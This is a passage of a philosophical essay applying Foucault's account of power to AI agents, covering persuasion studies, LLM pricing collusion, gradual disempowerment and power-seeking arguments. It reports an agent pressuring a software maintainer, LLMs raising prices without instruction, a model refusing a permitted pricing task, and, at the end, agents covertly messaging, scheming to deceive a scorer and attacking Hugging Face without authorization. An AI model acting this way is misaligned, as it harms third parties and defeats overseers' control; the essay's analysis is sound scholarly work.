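There could still have been a power relation even though the maintainer refused the code. Weber defines power as a chance of success, so on his definition the refusal suggests that the agent had little power. Foucault spoke in 1984 of relations in which some people "try to determine the conduct of others", and resistance is part of such relations. The agent also had some effect on what the maintainer did, since someone had to examine the code and reject it.

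It is harder to say whether the agent treated the maintainer as "a person who acts". AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports uncertainty about how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If Foucault's condition requires the agent to believe that the maintainer is a real person, nobody knows whether the agent met it. But the condition makes more sense if it concerns how the other person is treated, because an official who handles only case numbers can govern people he never thinks about. The agent treated the maintainer as someone whom pressure might persuade.

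The agent's own freedom is also uncertain. Agents took no unsanctioned action in 112 of the runs, so the challenge did not force them to. But this is weak evidence of freedom, because the runs used several models and random sampling can make even the same model behave differently between runs. The evidence would be stronger if the agent had dropped the pressure as soon as a permitted way of completing the challenge appeared. The agent itself was probably attempting to exercise power, since AISI had set the challenge but had not approved this way of pursuing it.

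### Persuading people better than professionals do

The maintainer resisted one agent, but AI systems can be very good at changing people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) first found that AI persuaded people more effectively than laypeople and elite competitive debaters did. Debaters may be better at winning arguments than at changing minds, so a third study used 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The canvassers moved people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI moved them by 5.9 points more (95 per cent confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

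A fourth study compared AI with professional canvassers at raising real money for charity, and people gave after talking to the AI. Donations matter more for Foucault's definition than changes in attitude do, because giving money is an action. The people who had been persuaded also rated their conversation partner on 14 items covering seven ways of encouraging donations, including information about the issue, emotional appeals, anticipated regret and moving from small commitments to larger ones.

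Some people would not call all of this power, since telling someone how many children a vaccine would save looks like ordinary communication. Foucault says that communication can have effects of power without being merely a form of it, so the same sentence could be information in one conversation and an exercise of power in another. In the experiments, the AI spoke to change what people thought or gave. That is enough for a power relation on his broad definition, even when every fact is true. But the persuaded person may have no reason to object.

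The results are strong evidence that AI can influence people in conversations, and weaker evidence that it plans to. An effective fundraiser may just say the right kind of thing at each turn, without planning ahead. The experimenters also set the objective and chose to use text, which may disadvantage fundraisers who mostly talk to people aloud. The results also don't show that people were unable to say no.

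Lazar adds that in an evenly divided electorate, a party that influences each voter very slightly may decide the result while having hardly any power over any one of them. Someone who looks only at a single conversation can miss this. A persuasive AI system could have small effects on a great many people in the same week, which no canvasser could do.

### When a gap in planning becomes domination

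In a January 1984 interview on the ethics of concern for the self (Foucault, 1997), Foucault said he was not sure he had spoken clearly about power when he first became interested in it. He now distinguished "strategic games", in which people try to influence one another and their positions can change, from states of domination, in which those positions are fixed. He used "strategic" in the ordinary sense of acting based on what one expects others to do. He placed techniques of government, such as ways of running a household or an institution, between the two.

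Foucault's example of domination was marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A wife could be unfaithful to her husband, take money from him or refuse him sex, but these were only tricks that never reversed the situation. Domination can therefore leave someone many options, as long as none of them changes who is in charge.

Freyenhagen (2026), in *A minimum of domination*, admits that Foucault's remarks are inconsistent, and thinks they make most sense if power relations lie on a continuum. Where a relation falls depends on how far the weaker party can resist or act differently, and on how far the roles can be reversed. A professor's power over a student falls well short of domination, because the student can contest a mark, make a complaint or ignore advice. The two dimensions can vary independently, since a modern marriage may have fairly fixed roles and still be much easier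 to leave than a marriage was in 1850.

Neither Foucault nor Freyenhagen asks what a gap in planning ability does to a power relation, so the answer has to be reconstructed, starting from Foucault's 1982 essay. Foucault says there that power reaches a limit when the stronger party can no longer steer people by calculation and has to react to what they have already done. A better planner reaches this limit later, because fewer things surprise it.

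Suppose the rent agent buys off the spokesman of a rent strike with a private discount. The tenants choose another spokesman, and the agent has an offer ready for her too. When they go to the newspapers, it has already prepared a letter from satisfied tenants praising the company. Like the wife in Foucault's example, the tenants keep resisting, but the terms of their tenancy stay the same.

But a difference in planning ability doesn't produce this result by itself. A grandmaster can beat a beginner at chess every time, but the beginner can still leave. The maintainer didn't have to outplan the agent, because the project's rules gave maintainers the right to say no. Such a veto works however clever the other side is, as long as the person using it notices what they are being asked to approve. The tenants would be in a similar position if they could easily move or if a court could void their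 contracts. How many positions with such a veto people will continue to hold across society is a separate question.

A gap in planning ability therefore becomes domination when people cannot leave, have no veto that works regardless of how well they plan, and find that the stronger party has planned for whatever else they try. If tenants protest often over several years and neither the rent nor the rules change in response, they are probably close to domination. If the agent regularly has to give up a policy, they are not, even if it wins most individual disputes.

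People can also widen the gap by believing in it. Freyenhagen distinguishes states of domination from what Foucault called "effects of domination", which he thinks arise when people accept a relation as more fixed than it has to be. For example, tenants who have heard that no one can outwit their landlord's AI agent may never organise, which would give the landlord much of the benefit of a perfect planner even if the agent is a mediocre one.

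### A standard for criticism

If power is everywhere and often harmless, Foucault needs a way to say which power relations are worth opposing. In the 1980s, Taylor, Nancy Fraser and Jürgen Habermas argued that he plainly wanted his readers to object to modern prisons and psychiatry but gave them no standard for telling acceptable power from unacceptable power.

Freyenhagen answers that Foucault stated his standard openly in the 1984 interview, when he said that people should play games of power "with a minimum of domination". He thinks the critics missed it because they expected a positive ideal with a philosophical foundation. One can know that domination is an evil without a theory of the good society. Foucault regarded all power as dangerous, because any power relation may harden into domination, but he did not regard all power as bad.

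Foucault's aim of keeping domination to a "minimum" answers the charge that he had no standard at all. It is a weaker answer to someone who asks why domination is wrong, though Freyenhagen thinks this demand for foundations rests on doubtful assumptions about what philosophy has to justify. Applying the standard also requires difficult comparisons. One housing policy might leave a few tenants unable to change their situation, while another might make change slightly harder for thousands. The standard doesn't settle which policy involves less domination, and the two may rank differently on each dimension of the continuum.

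Foucault's distinction between power and domination is still useful for judging AI agents. An AI fundraiser isn't objectionable merely because it is better than a human at raising money, as long as people can end the conversation and keep their money. But there is a strong reason to object if one agent sets the terms for every flat in a town and no tenant can get them changed, even if the agent is always polite and the rents are low.

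The standard also bears on the control of AI agents. Freyenhagen argues that domination is always an evil for Foucault but may sometimes be the lesser one, as when temporarily restraining a person prevents a rape. So a reader could accept Ayala's view that people have power over AI systems and still, without contradiction, support strict limits on an agent like the one that pressed the maintainer.

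## The case that AI agents are only new participants in the network

An AI agent that plans and exercises power over people is much like a mill owner at Mulhouse, whom Foucault never regarded as a counterexample to his idea of power without a strategist. Someone can therefore accept that machines now plan and still say that the network has only gained new participants.

The argument, which is a reconstruction, runs as follows:

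1. Foucault's network always contained deliberate planners, such as employers, philanthropists and police chiefs.
2. Their plans were tactics in his sense, because each had a limited aim and depended on conditions that the planner had not created.
3. A planner who gets better at pursuing a limited aim does not thereby become the author of the overall pattern.
4. AI agents pursue limited aims that somebody has given them, in conditions they did not create.
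5. So AI agents add participants to the network, and its strategies can still lack an author.

Premise 2 is true of most of the planners Foucault describes, but the Catholic Church after the Council of Trent had a very wide aim, so the premise needs the word "usually". Premise 3 is right as it stands. A mill owner who worked out exactly which rent would keep his workers would have had a steadier workforce but no more say over the school laws. However, the premise covers only skill, and a skilled planner may also try to widen its aim. Premise 4 is about today's agents and could stop being true.

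Economists have a case that would strengthen the argument, in which AI agents, each following its own plan, produced a pattern that nobody had asked them for.

### Two sellers that could not talk

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, set up a simulated market with two sellers, each of which left its pricing to a language model. A run lasted 300 periods. In every period both agents chose a price, a formula determined how much each sold, and each agent then learned both prices and its own sales and profit. With the currency unit set to 1, the first seller's sales were

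q₁ = 100 × exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. Each unit cost 1 to supply.

The competitive price is about 1.47. If both sellers charge it, each earns 22.29, and neither can gain in that period by changing its price alone. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 from each. Two separate sellers would find the monopoly price hard to maintain because, by the formula, one that cut its price to 1.65 while the other stayed at 1.92 would earn about 41 and leave its rival with less than 20.

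The agents did not know the formula and could communicate only through their prices. Nobody told them that the rival was a computer program. Each saw its costs, a suggested ceiling for its price, a record of the last 100 periods and its own notes from the previous period. Its main instruction was to maximise the user's profit in the long run. One version of the instructions also included a warning not to do anything that would undermine profitability, which in effect repeated this aim. The other included a reminder that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. Neither version mentioned collusion or retaliation.

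Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times with GPT-4 and looked at the last 50 periods. Prices exceeded the competitive level in both versions. Under the profitability wording they were much higher, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to a monopolist's.

In February 2026 the team repeated the profitability version with GPT-5.2, a model two years newer, and the average profit was 27.19. A standard index, which *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) takes over from earlier work by Calvano and colleagues, makes such results comparable:

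Δ = (achieved profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit, negative when they earn less, and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit. GPT-5.2's average profit gives an index of (27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29), or about 0.43, which means the agents captured about 43 per cent of the extra profit that a single owner could have made. The median profit was 29.19, which gives an index of 0.60, so some poor results pulled the average down.

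The agents' notes help to show whether planning had anything to do with this. Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, but fell by 0.038 when the sentence was about undercutting the rival. The effects are small. The researchers also erased some of the agent's other notes, but that alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions, so what the agents wrote did affect what they charged.

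But the notes contain little evidence of a plan for the market as a whole. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. Each agent seems to have pursued its own seller's profit, and buyers paid more as a result.

### What later experiments found

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The wording again affected prices, but prices were lower. Under the profitability wording, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, and about 5 per cent of runs ended above the monopoly price. Under the undercutting wording, the average price was below the competitive level. Therefore, not every pair of language models will produce high prices under every set of instructions.

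They also don't survive every change in the market. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), differences between the agents generally weaken collusion. An explicit instruction not to collude brought prices down almost to cost. Garra's warning in the prompt worked less well, leaving some prices above the competitive level. Charging the agents for the damages they could expect to pay worked better than the warning and brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding another active seller lowered them further.

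Researchers also disagree about what keeps prices high. On the usual theory of collusion, sellers keep prices high because they expect rivals to punish a cut. Fish and colleagues found behaviour consistent with this, since agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did. But the response was weak. Under the profitability wording, when a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent cut its own by an average of about 0.01 in the next period. That would hardly deter a seller who could raise its profit from 34 to 41 by cutting its price, unless agents responded much more harshly to large cuts than they did on average.

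*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) gives a stronger reason for doubt, from simpler programs that learn by trial and error which prices are profitable. In 1,024 pairs of these programs, prices settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. When the experimenters forced one program to undercut the other for a single period, the other nearly always cut its price too, and in 98 per cent of pairs both then went back to their old prices. These retaliatory cuts did not really deter cheating, although they looked exactly like a cartel disciplining a cheat. In 1,023 of the pairs, at least one program could still have earned more against its partner by pricing differently.

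These programs are not language models, so the result may not carry over. But it shows how deciphering a strategy from its effects, as Foucault recommends, can mislead. The observer would be right that prices were high and that price cuts drew a response, but wrong that the response was keeping prices high.

### How much of Foucault's mechanism is there

The pricing experiment contains the beginning and the end of the process Foucault described at Mulhouse. Each agent has its own problem and an explicit aim. Their tactics have an effect nobody requested, and someone who saw only the prices might well suspect an agreement. The tactics also support each other. A seller that charges 1.79 while its rival charges 1.50 earns about 17, less than under ordinary competition, so a high price pays only if the rival's price is high too.

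Most of the intermediate steps in Foucault's account are missing here. No third party finds a use for the high prices, no philanthropic society takes them up as a cause, and no parliament or employers' union spreads them to other towns. The sellers are also the same kind of participant with the same aim, whereas psychiatrists and magistrates had different aims.

Real markets could supply some of what the experiment leaves out. Fish and colleagues point to an online store where people share customised chatbots, including some for pricing, so competing sellers might give a model identical instructions. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso that is closer to Foucault's courts. In that work, platforms and sellers separately learned tactics that exploited the biases of AI shopping assistants. Their tactics complemented each other, and consumers lost out even though the platforms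 and sellers had no agreement.

The experiments therefore support the new-participants argument within a narrow range. They show that capable agents can produce a coherent pattern that none of them seems to have designed, but not that patterns across many institutions arise in the same way.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI systems never coordinated to seize power. It is the best-known account of such a process across a whole society, and it would suit the argument well, though it does not mention Foucault's strategies. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) had already argued that AI systems that do what people intend, and seek no power, can still leave people with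 less control over their lives.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the ways institutions depend on people. Some are deliberate, such as voting, boycotts and strikes. Others work without anyone intending them. Companies need workers and customers, and a state funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to answer less to them.

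If AI systems become cheaper and better than people at most work, each company has a reason to replace its staff, and companies that don't may lose business to those that do. Governments face similar pressure from rival governments. As workers lose wages, they lose some of their influence as customers and taxpayers. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of that money to shape law and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.

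An attempt to repair one part of the network can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost their job. People can buy food again, but they now depend on payments from a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that all this could happen "while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

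The account has much in common with Foucault's. Managers, ministers and AI agents all have limited aims, their tactics come to depend on one another, and nobody has to want the overall result. It also includes the kind of feedback loop that Elster demanded and that Foucault's history of the prison lacks, in which companies that replace people survive, so replacement spreads. But Kulveit and colleagues are forecasting, and a plausible loop is weaker evidence than one documented in a history.

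Kulveit and colleagues also differ from Foucault in mostly treating influence as something people have and can lose, which is close to the picture of power as a possession that he rejected. The process they describe has a direction, but it is hard to say what its aim would be, whereas an observer at Mulhouse could make out the aim of a settled and moral working class. The greatest difference is that Foucault's factories and schools took great trouble over people because they needed them to be useful, while the institutions in *Gradual Disempowerment* stop needing them.

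Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind treat technology as the driving force, include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society that moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and whether the state could restrain the market, and they argue that such efforts may fail or backfire. But Jedlička is right that they say little about who would organise against the change or what those people would want. Brenner made much the same complaint about Foucault's histories. A forecast that allowed for strikes, new parties and sudden changes of opinion would probably be more accurate.

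### Whether the firms are a hidden author

A sceptic may say that these patterns only seem to lack an author because we are looking at the agents and not at the company that chose them, wrote their instructions and kept the profits. Shariff (2026) argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that AI agents move power to whoever controls an agent's objective and permissions, rather than removing it from organisations. The framework is untested, but this observation is sensible, because someone who changes one line of an agent's instructions can change thousands of decisions at once.

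The company is certainly the author of the tactic. Whether it is also the author of the high prices depends on how far its choice determined them, and the experiments support the argument on this point. When one agent received the profitability wording and the other the undercutting wording, both still priced above the competitive level, but the agent with the undercutting wording earned more. The agent with the profitability wording charged less than it did when its partner had the same wording. A company that chose the profitability wording to get monopoly profits would have earned less than it hoped.

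Those who write the instructions may not even know what effect they will have. In theory, sellers who care less about the future should find it harder to keep prices high. Fish and colleagues therefore told agents that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit. The average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and price wars were 1.7 times as likely to appear in the agents' notes. Fish and colleagues also imagine a cautious merchant who asks a chatbot whether it would collude. When they asked GPT-4, the answer was no. Several merchants could get this answer, use the model in good faith and still overcharge their customers.

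The company that trained the model is a better candidate for the hidden strategist, since both sellers used the same model. Something in the training presumably made the agents tend to avoid price wars, although nobody knows what. But the company would be a strategist only if it had also intended the result, and there is no evidence that OpenAI wanted its model to raise prices in a simulated market.

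The pattern in the laboratory has no author, but the same pattern in a real market might have one, because the results are published and anyone can now read which wording went with higher prices. If a software company sold that wording to every seller in a market because it kept prices up, and prices fell when the company withdrew it, the company would be the strategist of that market. It would be deliberately reusing the pattern, much as the French police used delinquents, except that a single office would be doing the reusing.

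Who should pay for the damage is a separate question. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that competition law generally requires an agreement, and that lawyers are debating who is liable when no person intended to collude. Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance". A court could hold a company responsible for failing to check its pricing agent without finding that the company planned the result.

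### Whether anything could count against the argument

A more serious worry is that no evidence could count against the argument. If an agent runs a whole company, a defender can reply that a company is local, and if it runs a country, that countries exist within a world economy. Any planner looks local if one draws the network large enough, and premise 2 is then true whatever happens.

Foucault's strongest claim, that nobody directs the entire network of power, is almost certainly true, because no person or machine is likely ever to direct every family, school and court. But it tells us very little about AI, since it would still be true if an agent controlled the food supply of a continent.

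Foucault's weaker claim, that particular strategies often have no author, is easier to test, provided the defender says in advance which pattern he means, such as the price of flats in one town over five years. He would then have to give up the argument for that pattern if investigators found a strategist behind it. They would need to show that some planner had the aim before the pattern appeared, and that replacing this planner changes the pattern a lot while replacing the others changes it little.

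The experiments show that the effect of replacing a planner can vary from case to case. When Fish and colleagues gave one seller a differently worded prompt, the other seller's price changed too, so the outcome depended on the pair. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* describes a larger model that held to a high price and a smaller one that followed it. If the price collapsed when the experimenters replaced the larger model, but not when they replaced the smaller one, the larger model would be much closer to an author. It would still need to have aimed at the joint result, and its notes might provide evidence of that.

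Agents that can talk to each other would further test the new-participants argument. Those in the main pricing experiments could not, but Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models communicated in order to collude. A cartel that agrees on its prices has planned the pattern that results, so a defender who calls this one more local tactic should say what he would count as a strategy. If he can't, his argument depends only on how he chooses to use the word "local".

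Once we fix the pattern in advance, the argument becomes a falsifiable claim that the patterns AI agents produce usually involve several planners and don't depend on any single one. The pricing experiments support this for two sellers in a simple market. They don't show whether it holds for agents with wide aims and access to many institutions, or whether a thousand copies of one model should count as a thousand planners.

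### When nobody is left to refuse

Even if the argument succeeds, it is less reassuring than it sounds. The people who carry power in Foucault's network, such as foremen, clerks and bailiffs, can delay, bend the rules or refuse. The thesis that nobody devised the strategy doesn't depend on who carries it out, so it could remain true after machines had taken over all of these jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that replacing soldiers, police officers and officials with AI would remove a limit on the state. Soldiers and police officers can question or refuse an order, and officials use their judgement when they apply the law, so a government cannot mistreat the people it recruits from beyond a certain point. AI systems under firm control would not refuse from personal conviction, which makes them attractive to governments that value order above everything else.

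Foucault gave an example of such a refusal in a discussion with Maoist militants published in 1972. When war broke out in 1792 and the authorities called on the workers of Paris to fight, the workers replied that they would not leave until they had dealt with their enemies at home. The government could not ignore them because it needed soldiers, whereas a government with an army of machines could have. But refusal is not always admirable. These workers went on to kill prisoners, an act that Foucault was prepared to call at least an approximation to popular justice. Human carriers of power can be cruel or corrupt as well as merciful, so a tenant may sometimes prefer an AI agent to a spiteful rent collector.

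The loss is easy to miss because the people at the end of the chain keep all their own ways of resisting. If an eviction no longer requires a bailiff, tenants can still protest, but they can no longer hope that a bailiff will see their children and leave. They also lose a source of information, since a bailiff who dislikes his work may tell a newspaper about it. If tenants lose enough of these opportunities, their position comes closer to domination, even though no one has taken control of the housing market.

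Dependence on people matters as much as their power to refuse. At Mulhouse the workers' ability to leave was enough to get them houses. An owner whose machines did all the work would have had no reason to build the houses, and Foucault would have had no strategy of moralising the workers to describe. The pricing experiments are an extreme version of this situation. Their buyers are simulated by a formula, so they can buy less when the price goes up, but they cannot start a boycott or complain to a regulator.

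AI agents can refuse too. When Fish and colleagues were choosing a model, they tested Claude 2.1 in a market with a single seller, and in two of three runs it stopped setting prices. In one explanation it wrote that its advice "could potentially manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers". They recorded these runs as failures to produce valid output and used GPT-4, which had performed best in the trial. That was reasonable, since they needed a model that would do the task, and a company could switch models for the same reason. An employee who refuses can also lose her job, but her employer has to find and train a replacement, and meanwhile she can talk to her colleagues.

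## The case that AI agents could bring back the strategist

A pricing agent pursues one seller's profit, and the rent agent pursues one landlord's. But an agent that pursued a single aim across housing, courts, banks and schools could be the strategist whom Foucault told his readers not to look for. Whether it would prove him wrong depends on what kind of claim he was making.

### Three readings of "no headquarters"

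The claim that power has no headquarters could be an empirical finding about modern European societies, a rule of method for people who study power, or a conceptual truth about what power is. Foucault gives some support to each reading, and in one sentence he moves from one to another. He says we must not look to a central point for power's "condition of possibility, or in any case the viewpoint" from which we can understand it. A condition of possibility is something power could not exist without, while a viewpoint is only a good position from which to observe it.

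Foucault's text gives plain evidence for the empirical reading. He ends the "Method" chapter by saying that he prefers the model of strategy to the model of law because, in "Western societies", relations of force that had long found expression in war gradually moved into politics, and he adds that his choice is not a "theoretical preference". A historian can also check his denial that any ruling group directs the entire network. An AI agent that did direct the entire network would falsify the claim if Foucault meant it to hold for all time, but he probably didn't. He calls the monarchy based on law "characteristic yet transitory", and a network without a headquarters could be transitory too. An agent that took charge in 2040 would make his description out of date, but wouldn't show that it was wrong about the nineteenth century.

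"Let us not look for the headquarters" can also be read as advice. Foucault likewise writes that the analysis "must not assume" at the outset that the state is sovereign or that one group dominates everybody else. Facts can limit where this advice is useful, even though they can't prove it false. If one agent had written every rent letter in a town to serve one aim, a researcher who studied the letters landlord by landlord, and never asked about a common source, would miss the main point. The advice might still help the same researcher study how parents bring up their children.

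The conceptual reading relies on Foucault's definition of power as "the name that one attributes to a complex strategical situation", rather than an institution or a strength that some people have. Power relations are "strictly relational", and they exist only where there are many points of resistance. If power means this, nobody can keep all of it at a headquarters. A real strategist would not refute this claim, because it would still act through relations with people who can respond. But the claim is then weaker than it sounds, because one party could still dictate what happens in those relations.

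Arguing that nobody can direct the network because power is relational is therefore a mistake, since it uses the conceptual claim to defend the empirical one. The empirical reading best fits Foucault's sentence about the headquarters, and it is the only one under which a planning machine could prove him wrong.

### What a strategist of the whole network would need

Foucault never lists what a headquarters would have to be capable of, so these requirements are a reconstruction:

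1. It has one aim, which stays the same for long enough to guide many separate decisions.
2. It gets information from across the network, including information about the effects of what it does.
3. It can act within many local relations, such as those between landlords and tenants or doctors and patients.
4. It can foresee how others will respond, and adjust when they surprise it.
5. The overall pattern depends on it, so that a change in its aim would change the pattern.

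Dependence matters most, because a party could meet every other condition on the list and still make no difference. If a minister in 1840 had ordered the mill owners to house their workers when they were already doing so for their own reasons, he would not have been the strategist behind workers' housing.

An absolute monarch had a single will, but he could not see or reach most of his subjects in any detail. The Catholic Church did better because it had a priest in every parish, who heard in confession what no tax collector could find out. But the seal of confession forbade him to pass it on, so the bishops could reach people but learned little about them individually.

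The bourgeoisie also had reach, since its members owned the factories and the houses. But they had nowhere to agree on a common aim and no way to hold each other to one. A mill owner benefited from a settled workforce, but he also benefited from luring away his neighbour's best weavers.

Modern states come closest to having a strategist's information and reach, because they have schools, police, tax records and censuses. But ministries compete, governments change, and teachers and officials use their own judgement. Some twentieth-century dictatorships tried to remove these obstacles, and frightened officials then sent them false harvest figures. All of these candidates for strategist had to work through people, who have their own aims and tell their superiors only part of what they know. AI agents might reduce that difficulty.

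### Copies, shared habits, speed and reach

A company can run many copies of the same trained model at once. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at the same time on one of its internal platforms. A king with 30,000 officials had to manage people with their own families, debts and opinions. Copies of one model share the same training, so they may need less supervision to work toward a common goal. But each copy works on the goal in its instructions, so two copies working for rival landlords would compete with each other.

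Copies of a model can also act alike without communicating, because they share the same tendencies. Suppose the model behind the rent agent also drafts the town's housing rules, answers tenants' legal questions and sorts cases for the court. If its training left it with a slight bias towards orderly payment, all four uses would favour the landlord. A tenant who dealt with each office in turn would find the same bias everywhere and might well suspect a plan.

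There would be no plan unless some party aimed at the combined result. But the whole pattern would depend on the training of one model, and whoever retrained it could change the pattern at every office at once. No single change could have done that at Mulhouse. A strategist needs both an aim and a single point on which the pattern depends, and the town would have only the second. Someone could supply the aim later, for instance by noticing the preference and deciding to keep it.

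Speed mainly helps an agent adapt to other people's responses. A tenants' association that meets once a month is at a disadvantage against an agent that can rewrite every letter in an afternoon. But speed helps much less when the effects of a plan take a long time to appear. An agent that changed how a country teaches its children would have to wait years, like everyone else, to see what sort of adults they became.

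Companies and governments are giving agents reach by putting them to work inside many institutions. That reach does not give the agents shared information or a common aim. The bank's copy of a model normally cannot read the court's files unless somebody connects them.

### Whether agents would seek the position

A person or company could give many agents one aim. According to a well-known argument, capable agents with almost any aim might also seek power on their own. Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the underlying idea that some things are useful for nearly any goal. An agent trying to cure a disease and an agent trying to make paperclips will both do better with more money and computing power, and with nobody switching them off. Later writers grouped these things together as power.

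For a catastrophe to follow, it would also have to be hard for developers to be sure, before releasing an agent, that they had trained out its tendency to seek power. And an agent with superhuman abilities would have to be dangerous when it sought power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines only the argument's starting point, that power is useful for nearly any goal. He leaves open how hard it will be to train the tendency out.

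Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of probability distributions over outcomes. L(A) is the set of distributions that an agent could bring about from position A. If L(A) ⊂ L(B), B offers everything A offers and more, so B gives the agent more power. Tarsney then considers an agent whose goals we know nothing about. He represents this ignorance by drawing the goals at random, and assumes that the agent chooses whatever gives the best result on average. Such an agent is more likely to choose B than A, because B is at least as good for any goals and better for some. If B widens the agent's options in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose B.

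Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict, for every pair of positions, which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two. With four outcomes, for example, an agent in a blocking position can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. An agent in a promoting position can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

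| What the agent cares about | Chance of satisfaction when blocking | Chance of satisfaction when promoting |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding one disaster | 1 | 5/6 |
| Achieving one good outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The cautious agent prefers to block and the ambitious one prefers to promote, so we can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney concludes that there is truth in the claim about power, but it might have "limited predictive utility". The claim is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which suits almost any goal, than in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

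An agent that already gets most of what it wants has much less reason to try to gain nearly absolute power. As an invented example, suppose an agent values such power at 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a failed attempt at 0. If it values its present prospects at 0.5, the attempt is worthwhile once the chance of success exceeds 0.5/0.98, or about 51 per cent. If it values them at 0.9, the chance must exceed about 92 per cent.

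Tarsney's concept of power also differs from Foucault's, because an agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without opposing anybody. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping the others suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when the parties want different things and won't give way. An agent could therefore become more powerful in Tarsney's sense by buying computers, without gaining any more control over any tenant.

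The argument gives agents a motive to become strategists mainly when that position is already almost within reach. It doesn't explain how an agent would get that far in a world full of rivals, and it assumes that the agent's goals are effectively random. Companies choose how to train their agents, so we know more about those goals than Tarsney's model allows for, though perhaps not enough.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

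In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

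The agents' messaging began with tasks that were impossible by mistake. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. These were 22 per cent of the tasks, but 93 per cent of those that the agents discussed with one another. One agent concluded that it could not solve its task and left a note asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted over a thousand messages. The agent that left the note apparently thought that the others had all discovered messaging at the same time. It did not realise that its own note had started the discussion, which is close to Foucault's remark that people don't know "what what they do does".

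The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that the scoring program would also read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they organised large projects to deceive it. Some turned to Hugging Face for information about how the program worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in their answers.

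One agent looked much like a strategist, because it had an aim much wider than its own task and chose tactics and other agents to serve that aim. It took over the notes of the agent that had started the message board and wrote that it should delegate and "not own everything". It then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work traceable to it. It also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that were nearly out of computing budget and persuaded them to run experiments likely to ruin their own tasks.

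But the attack on Hugging Face did not depend on the agent with the hundreds of assignments. The agent that had started the board was the first to take an interest, another found a way in, and hundreds more changed what they were doing after a third confirmed the discovery. The agent with the hundreds of assignments joined later, because Hugging Face's systems might run part of the test. Its helpers found no sign of this, and it seemed to lose interest, although its run may simply have ended. By then other agents were coordinating the attack, and its share of the assignments had fallen to about 5 per cent.

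Most agents had their own reasons for joining. METR had AI systems examine the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 of them showed interest in the scorer or its code. Only 25 showed signs of following an assignment or a division of labour, and only 21 showed signs of wanting to help the others. METR did not check these classifications in detail. The example of other agents seems to have mattered too. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Foucault wrote in 1976 that tactics attract and propagate one another, and in this case they did so within hours.

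On 12 July all eleven of the most important coordinators stopped running and the attack faded. A large share of the other agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside had shut them down. The attack had also found little of use about the scorer. We therefore can't tell whether it failed because it lost its coordinators, because it lost so many other agents, or because it was producing too little.

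The agents did coordinate, but unevenly. One asked the others for permission to email a researcher for access to data, and dropped the idea when another agent objected. Another gave its peers about forty seconds to object to a risky proposal and then went ahead. Agents sometimes overwrote one another's work and complained about it. METR found one agent that refused to join because it judged the activity malicious, but none that tried to warn a human.

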